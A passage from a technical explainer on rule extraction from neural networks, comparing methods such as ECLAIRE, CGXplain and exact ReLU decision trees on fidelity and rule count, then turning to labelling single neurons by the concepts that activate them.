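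Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the multiplication by replacing the whole IF part of a rule at once. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule set and record the network's predicted label for every training example.
2. Take one hidden layer and record its activations on the same examples.
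3. Use C5.0 to learn rules that predict the network's labels from these activations.
4. Take one of these rules and mark each training example as true or false, depending on whether it satisfies the rule's entire IF part.
5. Use C5.0 again to learn rules that predict this true-or-false mark from the network's inputs.
6. Keep the rules that predict "true", attach the label of the rule from step 4, and add them to the final rule set.
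7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every rule, and steps 2 to 6 for every hidden layer.

To classify a new input, all the final rules that apply to it vote, and a default label covers inputs that satisfy no rule.

For "*h₂* > 0.5 and *h₁* ≤ 0.6", DeepRED needs two trees and combines each path in one with each path in the other, while ECLAIRE needs one tree. If the replacements for two rules contain 10 and 15 rules, ECLAIRE adds 25 rules to the final set. ECLAIRE's worst-case running time is polynomial instead of exponential. It is proportional to *dN*³*m* for *d* hidden layers, *N* training examples and at most *m* neurons or inputs in a layer.

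ECLAIRE relates each hidden layer directly to the inputs, so its final rules contain no intermediate steps and don't show how one layer builds on another. Each layer contributes its own input-output rules, and the layers vote on the prediction.

The second drawback appears in Grosse's XOR network. The IF part "*h₁* is on and *h₂* is off" is equivalent to XOR, so step 5 still has to fit a greedy tree to XOR. ECLAIRE would do better on a network with one neuron for "*x₁* without *x₂*" and another for "*x₂* without *x₁*", because a greedy tree can learn each of these. Its success on a function like XOR therefore depends on how the network splits the function among its neurons.

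### ECLAIRE's results and when hidden layers help

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared these methods with a black-box use of C5.0 on six tasks. Their XOR task has 1,000 examples of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is the XOR of the first two after rounding. Two tasks use the activity of about 1,000 genes in breast tumours to predict either the tumour's oestrogen-receptor status or its tissue type. MAGIC and MiniBooNE separate particle-physics signals from background events, and Letters identifies capital letters from 16 measurements of their images. The table gives each method's fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets:

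| Task | Black-box C5.0 | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0% (1) | 88.1% (9,150) | 88.2% (3,337) | 91.4% (87) |
| Receptor status | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (4,141) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) |
| Tissue type | 89.3% (13) | 89.3% (599) | 89.4% (71) | 89.4% (30) |
| MAGIC | 85.4% (58) | 81.0% (5,143) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1% (151) | 86.4% (263) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) |
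| Letters | 60.3% (468) | 4.1% (16,203) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) |

These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tuned tree size on the same test data they used for scoring. They did this for every method, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute numbers. DeepRED and REM-D needed heavily pruned trees to finish the larger tasks within six hours, which explains their low fidelity there. The DeepRED version in the table also uses C5.0.

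On XOR, black-box C5.0 produced a single rule with no conditions, which gives every input the same label. ECLAIRE did far better, and its rules rarely mention the eight irrelevant inputs. But it produced 87 rules, and four are enough for this task, one for each quadrant formed by the first two inputs. Those four rules reproduce the correct labels exactly, so their fidelity would equal the network's accuracy of 96.6%, which is higher than ECLAIRE's fidelity.

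Using the hidden layers made much less difference on the other tasks. For receptor status, ECLAIRE's fidelity was 1.7 percentage points higher than that of black-box C5.0, with about twice as many rules. On MiniBooNE, its fidelity was half a point higher, but it produced ten times as many rules and took 49 minutes instead of a minute and a half. For tissue type, the two methods were practically equal. That task is also a poor test because 91.3% of the tumours are of one type, so always predicting that type would be more accurate than any of the extracted rule sets.

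ECLAIRE did worse than the black-box method on Letters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that with 26 classes, only a few training examples satisfy any one hidden-layer rule, and C5.0 learns poorly when so few examples are labelled "true". When they treated the inputs as an extra layer, ECLAIRE produced 1,842 rules and its fidelity rose to 64.7%, above the black-box method's 60.3%. The rules still disagreed with the network on more than a third of the letters.

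Hidden layers therefore helped a lot only where a greedy tree could not find a useful first split on the inputs. The small gains elsewhere may not come from the network's internal structure, because ECLAIRE combines rule sets from several layers, and combining many imperfect classifiers often improves predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare this to random forests, which combine many decision trees. A fairer test would compare ECLAIRE with a combination of equally many black-box rule sets, but their experiments do not include one.

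### Why the number of rules varies between runs

The number of rules DeepRED extracted on XOR varied widely between runs. Over five runs, each with different training data and a newly trained network, it averaged 9,150 rules with a standard deviation of about 16,010. REM-D averaged 3,337 rules with a standard deviation of 6,281, and ECLAIRE averaged 87 with a standard deviation of only 16. On the receptor task, DeepRED's standard deviation was again about twice its average.

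REM-D's developers had suggested that some trained networks have hidden layers that are easier to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead blame how DeepRED and REM-D combine trees. Small changes in the training data can change a decision tree considerably, and multiplication magnifies these changes. In the earlier example with three rounds of replacement, using four replacement rules per condition instead of three would raise the final count from about 4.8 million to 268 million, a factor of 56. ECLAIRE's much smaller variation supports this explanation but does not rule out some effect of the networks themselves.

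Many of ECLAIRE's rules also seem unnecessary. Using only half of the training data for extraction roughly halved the number of rules and lowered fidelity by no more than half a percentage point.

### Smaller rule sets

*CGXPLAIN* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaced the greedy trees with column generation, a technique from linear programming. It starts with a few candidate rules and finds the best combination, with a penalty for the number and length of the rules. It then uses the solution to look for another rule that would improve the combination, and repeats. Because it evaluates whole rules, it can pick "*x₁* is high and *x₂* is low" even when neither condition is useful alone.

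CGXplain has a black-box version and a layer-based one. The layer-based version starts from the black-box rules and uses the hidden activations to predict where those rules disagree with the network. It rewrites the corrections in terms of the inputs and keeps only those that raise fidelity. The table again shows fidelity and the average number of rules. The credit task is to predict whether homeowners will repay a loan.

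| Task | Black-box version | Layer-based version |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 92.4% (3.6) | 92.4% (3.6) |
| Receptor status | 93.7% (4.2) | 94.7% (5.9) |
| Tissue type | 89.1% (5.2) | 89.6% (6.8) |
| MAGIC | 90.4% (5.0) | 91.5% (7.4) |
| Credit | 91.1% (3.6) | 92.4% (5.1) |

On XOR, CGXplain's black-box version achieved slightly higher fidelity than ECLAIRE with fewer than four rules and no access to the hidden layers. Bayesian rule sets, another black-box method, reached 91.3% with nine rules, while RIPPER, which builds its rules greedily, reached only 53.5%. The failure in the earlier experiment therefore came from the greedy search, and using the hidden layers was one way to avoid it.

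CGXplain's XOR rules were also more accurate (96.7%) than faithful (92.4%), so they hide some of the network's mistakes.

Using the hidden layers raised fidelity by 0 to 1.3 percentage points. Hemker and colleagues conclude that hidden layers help more on harder tasks, because the largest gain was on the credit task, where the network was only just over 70% accurate. But they tested only five tasks, and the gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs only on the credit task. The comparison with ECLAIRE on that task is also unclear, because the reported fidelity of 66.5% and accuracy of 84.9% look swapped. Rules that imitate a network with just over 70% accuracy are unlikely to be 84.9% accurate.

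CGXplain gives the same rules every time it runs on the same network and data, whereas ECLAIRE's rules can change with the random seed. Retraining the network can still change CGXplain's rules. Hemker and colleagues also ranked the inputs by their importance in the rules and compared this ranking with those that SHAP and LIME, another local scoring method, gave for the network. CGXplain's ranking agreed with these more closely than ECLAIRE's did. This is evidence that the rules use the right inputs, but not that they combine them correctly, since AND, OR and XOR of the same inputs can all give the same ranking.

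*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to imitate a larger one, and learns the shape of each neuron's activation function. The turning points and bends of these functions become thresholds in the rules. On MAGIC, this produced 44 rules with an accuracy of 84.4%, while ECLAIRE produced 396 rules with an accuracy of 84.6%.

The rule count makes Bern2Edge look simpler than it is, because each of its conditions can involve a weighted sum of up to three inputs, while ECLAIRE's conditions involve only one. A separate decision tree handles inputs that no rule covers. The reported fidelity of 91.8% is not comparable with ECLAIRE's, since it measures agreement with Bern2Edge's own network. Gamal El-Din and colleagues do not compare their method with CGXplain, which had already reached the same accuracy on MAGIC with about seven rules.

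### Networks designed to be read as rules

Every method so far produces an approximation, except in simple cases such as the 2-of-3 neuron. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, instead trains networks whose neurons can be exact logical operations. All inputs and activations lie between 0 and 1. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, each bias is a whole number, and the activation function cuts off sums below 0 or above 1:

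$$\psi(s) = \min(1, \max(0, s))$$

A neuron with *p* weights of 1 and *n* weights of −1 computes AND if its bias is 1 − *p*, and OR if its bias is *n*. A weight of −1 negates its input. For example, *ψ*(*x₁* + *x₂* − *x₃* − 1) is "*x₁* and *x₂* and not *x₃*", because the sum reaches 1 only when the first two inputs are 1 and the third is 0. Changing the bias from −1 to 1 gives "*x₁* or *x₂* or not *x₃*". These operations come from Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can be partly true. If every neuron fits one of the two patterns, the resulting formula is equivalent to the network, so its fidelity is 100%.

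The first drawback is that even simple neurons can fail to match the patterns. With three weights of 1, AND needs a bias of −2 and OR needs 0. A bias of −1 gives 2-of-3 on binary inputs (true when at least two are true), which is neither AND nor OR. Leandro's procedure then splits the neuron into a chain of two-input operations and picks the closest match. For 2-of-3, the candidates are "(*x₁* or *x₂*) and *x₃*" and "(*x₁* and *x₂*) or *x₃*", or the same formulas with the inputs reordered. Each is wrong in one of the eight possible cases. An exact version takes four neurons, one AND for each pair of inputs and an OR to join them.

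Training is a much bigger problem. Leandro tried three ways of pushing the weights to whole numbers, with ten trials of each on six small data sets. The highest average accuracy any method reached was 71.4%, on an artificial benchmark called MONK-3. One trial on that benchmark produced the only formula in the experiments that Leandro counts as fully exact. The formula, "NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)", was 97.2% accurate; each name in it stands for a particular shape or colour. One training method usually ended up giving every input the same label. Another never reached whole-number weights on a breast cancer data set.

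Leandro also presents a heart-disease formula that uses five of 22 inputs and was 85.0% accurate on 61 test patients. That accuracy is not typical of the training method, which scored 60.0% in all ten trials of the main comparison, about the same as calling every patient healthy.

Extra connections that carry a layer's input around it made training more reliable in some cases. Under one training method, nine of ten heart-disease networks reached whole-number weights with these connections, and none did without them. Leandro proves that a neuron joining such a connection to the layer's output is always an AND or an OR if its bias is −1 or 0. This holds however complicated the layer is, but it makes only the joining neuron readable.

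An exact formula can also be hard to understand when its inputs are not binary. In Łukasiewicz logic, *x* AND *y* equals *x* + *y* − 1, or 0 if that is negative, so joining two half-true statements with AND gives a completely false one. A doctor who reads "normal blood pressure and no blocked vessels" in the usual way would misjudge how the formula treats borderline patients.

The experiments cover only two-class tasks, and one of the three training methods becomes impractical for very large networks. The approach also requires training a new network from scratch. Rounding an existing network's weights to −1, 0 or 1 would generally change its predictions, so the resulting formula would describe a different network.

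## Why do faithful rules multiply when there are many inputs?

Many inputs do not always lead to many rules. In the breast tumour experiments, for example, CGXplain needed only about six rules for a network with about 1,000 inputs, because a few genes were enough to predict most of the network's outputs.

Rule sets grow large when the output depends on many inputs together and the rule format can't express that dependence briefly. Extra inputs also make short rules harder to find and often lead to conditions that mean nothing to a reader.

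### The number of possible rules

A rule such as "IF *x₁* = 1 and *x₄* = 0 THEN 1" can require each binary input to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, so *d* inputs allow 3ᵈ possible IF parts. For 20 inputs that is about 3.5 billion, which a computer could check in a few seconds at a billion per second. For 40 inputs the same computer would need 385 years. A 28 × 28 image with black or white pixels allows about 10³⁷⁴ IF parts.

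Extraction methods therefore check only a small selection of the possible rules, and they may miss a short rule set, as ECLAIRE did on the XOR task. A better search, such as CGXplain's, can fix this.

### Functions that have no short rules

Some functions have no short rule set for any search to find. Parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, is the standard example. Flipping any single input reverses the output, so a rule that ignores even one input is wrong on half of the cases it covers. An exact rule must therefore mention all *d* inputs, so it covers only one combination of values. Half of the 2ᵈ combinations contain an odd number of 1s, so an exact rule set needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ rules, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. Fidelity falls in proportion to the number of rules dropped, and 99% fidelity still takes about 514,000 rules.

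A small network with 441 weights and biases computes the same function. It extends Grosse's XOR network to 20 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, where neuron *hₖ* switches on if at least *k* inputs are 1. The output is *h₁* − *h₂* + *h₃* − … − *h₂₀*. If seven inputs are 1, the first seven neurons are on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

Rules can be just as compact if they may refer to intermediate results. One step takes the XOR of *x₁* and *x₂*, the next takes the XOR of that result and *x₃*, and so on. Two rules and an ELSE are enough for each of the 19 steps, which makes 38 rules in total. The number of rules explodes when every rule must lead directly from the inputs to the output, which is also why DeepRED's rules multiplied.

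Networks in practical use rarely compute parity, but M-of-N neurons cause a milder version of the problem: 10-of-20 takes 184,756 separate AND rules.

Continuous inputs add another mismatch. Suppose a network outputs 1 when *x₁* exceeds *x₂*, and both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The boundary is a diagonal line, which rules of the form "IF *x₁* > *a* and *x₂* < *b* THEN 1" can only approximate with a staircase. With optimal thresholds, 99% fidelity takes 25 rules and 99.9% takes 250. An exact copy would need infinitely many. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) point out in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* that this is true of slanted boundaries in general. A rule that tests a weighted sum, such as *x₁* − *x₂* > 0, can represent the boundary exactly.

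*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) examines the opposite translation, from box-shaped rules to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Kumar measures a function's complexity as roughly the total size of the weights such a network needs to represent it, given unlimited neurons. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a box has infinite complexity. Blurring the edges evenly in all directions makes the complexity finite, but Kumar's upper bound on it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

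The difficulty disappears if only the final label matters. Kumar constructs a smooth score with finite cost that reproduces the box exactly when thresholded into a label. Fidelity compares labels, so a rule set can have perfect fidelity even though its sharp edges misrepresent how gradually the network's score changes.

### Networks as exact decision trees

Any ReLU network can be translated exactly into rules if the conditions can include weighted sums. Once we know which neurons are on (have a positive output), the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its output is a single weighted sum of the inputs. A decision tree can test one neuron at a time, layer by layer, and put the matching weighted sum at each leaf.

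For example, let *h₁* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*), let *h₂* = ReLU(*x₂* − *x₁*), and let the output be *h₁* + *h₂*. On binary inputs, this network computes XOR. Two on-or-off questions give four paths:

- Both neurons are on. This is impossible, because *x₁* − *x₂* and *x₂* − *x₁* can't both be positive.
- Only *h₁* is on, and the output is *x₁* − *x₂*.
- Only *h₂* is on, and the output is *x₂* − *x₁*.
- Neither is on, and the output is 0.

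Nguyen and colleagues automate this conversion and delete the contradictory paths. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exact tree, but notes that finding and storing all its regions is difficult.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows both why exact trees are appealing and how quickly they grow. A small network trained to compute *x*² from a single input has four hidden neurons, so its tree starts with 16 leaves. Many tests are redundant, such as checking whether *x* is below 0.32 when it is already known to be below −1.16. Removing them reduces the tree to five leaves without changing any output. This tree is easy to read, and its uneven thresholds show that the network did not learn the symmetry of *x*². But a first layer with 64 neurons produces 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion, before pruning.

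Many of those branches are contradictory, and how many remain depends heavily on the number of inputs. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that a newly initialised network has, on average, at most about as many on-or-off patterns as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. Trained networks stayed close to this bound in the paper's experiments. With 100 neurons and two inputs, the bound is 10,000 patterns, out of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations. With 784 inputs and fewer than about 10,000 neurons, the bound is larger than the number of possible combinations, so it rules out none of them.

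Exact trees are therefore practical mainly for networks with few inputs. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converted networks for two simulated control tasks, one with two inputs and one with four. The trees grow only polynomially with the width of the largest hidden layer. Formally checking the controller's behaviour, which does not require anyone to read the tree, was up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network in one task and twice as fast in the other.

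An exact tree would be hard to read even if it fitted on a page. For an image, each test can be a weighted sum of 784 pixels, which is no clearer than the neuron it came from. The tree also hides the fact that its branches share parameters in the network. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, designed networks in which *M* neurons represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because the leaves reuse the same parameters. Writing out such a tree repeats those few parameters many times. An exact tree has a fidelity of 100% but explains little unless it is also small.

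### How short can a rule for a hidden neuron be?

*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) recommends training a tree to imitate a deep network rather than trying to explain the network's decisions through its individual hidden units. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Simon Odense and Artur d'Avila Garcez tested whether this pessimism about hidden units was justified. They searched for the best M-of-N rule to describe each neuron in terms of the previous layer, under different limits on rule length.

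Their method gives each rule *R* a loss, and lower is better:

$$L(R) = E(R) + \beta\,C(R)$$

*E*(*R*) is the share of test examples on which the rule and the neuron disagree about whether the neuron is on. *C*(*R*) is the rule's complexity, and *β* sets how heavily complexity counts. To measure complexity, Odense and Garcez write the M-of-N rule as separate AND rules and count all the conditions. There is one AND rule for each choice of *M* conditions out of *N*, with *M* conditions in each. They then take the logarithm and divide by its largest possible value for a neuron with *n* inputs, so that *C* runs from 0 to 1:

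$$C(R) = \frac{\log\left[M\binom{N}{M}\right]}{\log\left[K\binom{n}{K}\right]}, \qquad K = \left\lceil \tfrac{n+1}{2} \right\rceil$$

The search works as follows:

1. Choose the threshold for calling the neuron "on" that gives the most information about the network's predicted label.
2. For each of the neuron's inputs, choose the threshold that gives the most information about whether the neuron is on. Put a NOT in front of inputs with negative weights.
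3. Sort the inputs by the size of their weights.
4. For every *N*, take the first *N* inputs and try every *M* from 1 to *N*. Also try the rules "always on" and "always off".
5. Keep the rule with the lowest loss.

Sorting the inputs by weight leaves far fewer rules to search. A neuron with 25 inputs has about 419 million M-of-N rules even after step 2 has fixed the thresholds and NOTs, but only 325 of them use the heaviest inputs first. *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* (Odense, 2019) proves that searching only these rules finds the most accurate M-of-N rule if the inputs are binary and all combinations are equally common. The guarantee doesn't hold for correlated inputs, because the second of two nearly identical inputs adds little information, however heavy its weight.

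Odense and Garcez illustrate the method with a neuron in the first layer of a network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The neuron receives a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. As *β* rises, the best rule becomes shorter:

| Rule | Error | Separate AND rules | Conditions in them | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 2.5% | 1,287 | 6,435 | 0.49 |
| 3-of-4 | 4.3% | 4 | 12 | 0.14 |
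| 1-of-1 | 13% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The paper prints these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but they are almost certainly fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. For a similar rule, Odense gives an error of 0.061 and an accuracy of 93.9%, so that error is a fraction.

Among these three rules, 5-of-13 has the lowest loss when *β* is below about 0.05, 3-of-4 when it is between 0.05 and 0.63, and 1-of-1 above that. For this neuron, 3-of-4 seems like a good compromise, since it is 1.8 percentage points less accurate than 5-of-13 but expands to four AND rules instead of 1,287. In M-of-N form, however, each of these two rules fits on one line.

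### Inner layers and output layers

Results on larger networks were mixed. Odense and Garcez trained three convolutional networks on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Each network had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 neurons and an output layer with one neuron per digit. The search for rules used the network's true activations as the inputs to each layer, so errors from earlier layers could not accumulate.

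The inner layers often had no rule that was both short and accurate. In the network with tanh neurons, whose activations level off at −1 and 1, rules for the second layer had an average error of 6.6% even at a complexity of 0.18. The layer of 128 neurons was even harder to describe with rules in two of the three networks, where its errors stayed unacceptably high however complex the rules were. Odense and Garcez suspect that these neurons have many inputs that are each too weak to be included in a rule but matter collectively.

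A made-up neuron shows how this can happen. It has one binary input with a weight of 1 and 100 others with a weight of 0.1, and it switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 5.5. If all inputs are independent and equal 1 half the time, the rule "on if the heavy input is 1" is right only 84% of the time. Adding any one other input to the rule would barely improve it.

The search is probably not the main cause of the failures. Odense and Garcez compared it on small networks with CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists. At similar complexity, their rules were at most about three percentage points less accurate than those from CORELS. But CORELS could not handle larger networks and ran out of memory on one for DNA promoters. A more thorough search might still find better rules for the inner layers.

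Output layers were much easier. Some rules used as few as three of the 128 neurons in the previous layer, and such compact rules were often more than 99% accurate. The table gives the average accuracy for three networks, with complexity in brackets. Olivetti is a set of face photographs, and the network has to recognise the person in each one.

| Data set | Neurons feeding the output | No penalty | *β* = 0.1 |
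|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti faces | 256 | 100% (0.03) | 99.9% (0.024) |
| MNIST | 128 | 99.6% (0.70) | 98.7% (0.06) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 99.3% (0.28) | 98.8% (0.06) |

The complexity scale is logarithmic, so the penalty reduces the number of conditions much more than it reduces the complexity score. With 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.70 corresponds to roughly 10²⁷ conditions in separate AND rules, and 0.06 to a few hundred. On MNIST, this reduction lowers accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

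These accuracies make the rules seem closer to the network than they are. An output neuron for one digit should be on for only about a tenth of the images, so the rule "always off" would be about 90% accurate. The accuracies are also averaged over single neurons. If each of ten rules is wrong on 1.3% of images and the errors fall on different images, 13% of images have at least one wrong rule. The rules can also differ from the network on unusual inputs. On 1,000 images altered to fool the MNIST network, the network got every label wrong while the most complex rules got 376 right, so the two disagreed on at least 37.6% of the images.

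Rule extraction did not succeed for every output layer either. The third MNIST network learned to reconstruct images without labels before its output layer was added. The paper's abstract lists such networks among the successes, but its results section reports no accurate rules of any complexity for that output layer.

Rules for the output layer also describe the decision in terms of 128 neurons that still need an explanation. Odense did not try to chain the rules from different layers together, because the least accurate layer would limit the accuracy of the whole chain.

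### Pixels and patches

Even a short, accurate rule may be meaningless to a reader. For example, "the pixel in row 12, column 19 is darker than 0.11" does not describe anything a person recognises in a digit. Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2020) make this objection to ordinary rules for images in *Rule Extraction from Binary Neural Networks with Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, and propose rules about small windows of pixels instead.

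*Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) also uses groups of pixels. A small network first learns to predict an image's class from a single patch, usually 7 × 7 pixels, and the patch's location. A second, larger network receives the whole image and the predictions for every patch. The extracted rules explain the second network, and their conditions can refer to a pixel or a patch's probability for some class. One rule for the digit 0 requires three patches to look like parts of a 0 and one pixel to be dark. It applies to 3,362 training images and classifies all of them correctly.

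Boutay and colleagues applied the method to MNIST, to CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and to FER2013 (faces, here sorted into happy and not happy):

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FER2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the second network | 5,624 | 9,832 | 5,666 |
| Rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
| Average conditions per rule | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Average training images per rule | 473 | 6.2 | 23.4 |
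| Fidelity on test images | 99.05% | 76.55% | 91.49% |
| Test images that no rule covers | 2.1% | 24.4% | 16.0% |

CIFAR-10 needed 12 times as many rules as MNIST with fewer than twice as many inputs. FER2013 needed four times as many with almost the same number of inputs and only two classes. The number of inputs can't explain the difference. Boutay and colleagues attribute it to variety, since digits are centred and similar in size, while a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any scale and from any angle. A condition tied to a fixed location has to be repeated for each arrangement.

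The CIFAR-10 rule set is close to a lookup table, with almost one rule for every two of its 50,000 training images. Its test fidelity is inflated because Boutay and colleagues count an image that no rule covers as agreement with the network. On images covered by at least one rule, fidelity works out to about 69%. Their method requires every rule to be perfect on the training images, which increases the number of rules. They report a single run for each data set.

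### Many rule sets with the same fidelity

When inputs are correlated, many different rule sets can describe the same network equally well. Suppose a rule has ten conditions, and each of its inputs has a twin that always takes the same value in the data. Swapping any input for its twin doesn't change the rule's predictions on that data, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the rule with identical fidelity. Neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same value, so a huge number of such swaps are possible in rules about images.

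Rules can also overlap without any twins. In experiments by Boutay and colleagues, an average of about 14 correct rules applied to each MNIST training image. One CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck satisfied both a rule that relied on several single pixels and a rule that used only patches, one of which had to look like part of a frog. A user who received only the first rule would form a very different idea of how the network recognises trucks from a user who received only the second.

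In some cases, testing the network on inputs that separate the twins can show which choice is right. In others, the choices differ only in wording. For example, OR can be written as "IF *x₁* = 1 THEN 1; IF *x₁* = 0 and *x₂* = 1 THEN 1" or as the same rules with *x₁* and *x₂* swapped. Both versions are correct for every possible input, so no experiment on the network can favour either one.

### What smaller rule sets give up

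Pruning removes parts of the network or of the rule set. Deleting contradictory or redundant rules does not reduce fidelity, as in Aytekin's tree for *x*². Aytekin also suggests deleting leaves that no training example reaches. This can shrink a tree dramatically when it has billions of leaves, far more than there are examples, but the smaller tree no longer describes the network on unfamiliar inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe methods that simplify the network before extraction. The rules then describe the simplified network, so their fidelity to the original must be checked separately. Pruning works badly when many weak inputs matter together, because each one looks dispensable.

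Grouping replaces many inputs with fewer, larger units. A rule about a 5 × 5 window of black or white pixels has 3²⁵ possible IF parts, or about 850 billion, compared with 10³⁷⁴ for the whole image. A window rule can also apply at every position, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each place an object might appear. In the published version of their paper, Burkhardt and colleagues report that window rules built from a network's layers approximated it better than black-box extraction did. They say they do not aim to explain individual classifications.

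When inputs are grouped, the condition itself may need explaining. The patch conditions of Boutay and colleagues depend on a separate network that identifies the right class from a single patch only 51% of the time on MNIST and 33% on CIFAR-10. A rule that requires "a patch that looks like a frog" is short because the complicated computation happens in that network. Rules over concepts that people can name, such as "wheel" or "sky", also leave unexplained how the network detects the concept.

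A rule can be shorter if it only has to hold in one region, as with anchors, but it then covers fewer data points. In the extreme case, a ReLU network is exactly one weighted sum within a region where no neuron switches on or off, but that region may contain only one data point. Local rules also stay long if the function is no simpler within the region. For parity on 20 inputs, a rule that guarantees even one prediction still has to include all 20.

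## What can the activation of a single neuron show?

A rule that describes a hidden neuron in terms of pixels or earlier neurons is often long or inaccurate. Researchers can instead describe the neuron by what the inputs that activate it have in common. The description "this neuron responds to table lamps" is short because it uses a concept people already have, but it doesn't explain how the network detects lamps.

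The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run many inputs through the network and record the neuron's activation for each.
2. Choose a threshold above which the neuron counts as firing.
3. Look at the inputs with the highest activations and describe what they share.
4. Check on new inputs whether the neuron fires when the description applies, and only then.

In Grosse's XOR network, *h₁* fires on three of the four possible inputs, and "at least one input is 1" describes exactly when it fires. A neuron in an image or language network can fire on thousands of inputs, and nobody can look at all of them.

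### How top-activating examples mislead

People tend to look only at a neuron's top-activating examples, the ten or twenty inputs with the highest activations. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 1,000 photographs, 60 of dogs and 40 of wolves. These are the only photographs of dogs or wolves in the set, and 200 of the remaining photographs show other animals. The 20 highest activations all come from photographs of dogs.

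Someone who looks at those 20 photographs will probably write "dog", and all 20 will seem to confirm it. But "animal" fits all 20 as well, and so does the correct description, "dog or wolf". Two measures separate them:

$$\text{recall} = P(\text{description applies} \mid \text{neuron fires}), \qquad \text{precision} = P(\text{neuron fires} \mid \text{description applies})$$

A third measure, intersection over union (IoU), combines the two. It is the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the description applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

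| Description | Fits the top 20 | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Animal | 100% | 100% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Dog or wolf | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The label "dog" is too narrow, since it covers only 60% of the firings. "Animal" covers every firing but is too broad, because the neuron fires for only a third of the 300 animals. Neither error can be seen from the top 20 inputs, which include no weaker firings and no cases where the neuron stays off.

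### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the search for descriptions of neurons in image networks. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most kinds of concept, the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept.

A neuron in a convolutional network computes the same weighted sum at every position in an image, so its activations form a map of where it responds. The method compares this map with the labels:

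1. Find the activation that neuron *k* exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
2. For each image *x*, enlarge the map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above that threshold. Call the marked region *Mₖ*(*x*).
3. For each concept *c*, take the region *L_c*(*x*) that the labels assign to it.
4. Add up the overlaps over all images and divide by the combined area:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

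5. Give the neuron the label of the concept with the highest score, if that score exceeds 0.04.

If the neuron's region has 100 pixels, the lamps have 150 and the two share 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25.

The cutoff of 0.04 is low. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share only 8% of their area. It is still well above chance, since a region covering a random 0.5% of the pixels would score at most about 0.005. The label "lamp" therefore means that the neuron fires on lamps much more often than chance would predict, but it may also fire on many other things. The measure also gives low scores for large concepts. If sky covers 5% of the pixels, a neuron that fires only on sky can score only about 0.1, because it fires at 0.5% of positions.

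The labels are limited to Broden's vocabulary. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of one network but only 37% in the first, where Broden had no words for many of the simple patterns that neurons detected.

Bau and colleagues also compared single neurons with random mixtures of neurons. They replaced the 256 neurons in a layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. In that network, single neurons were much easier to label than random mixtures. The test didn't include mixtures chosen to be easy to interpret.

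### Formulas made of several concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for formulas that join Broden's concepts with AND, OR and NOT, because a single label can't express "dog or wolf". Their search works like the one in Anchors, but at each step it keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU.

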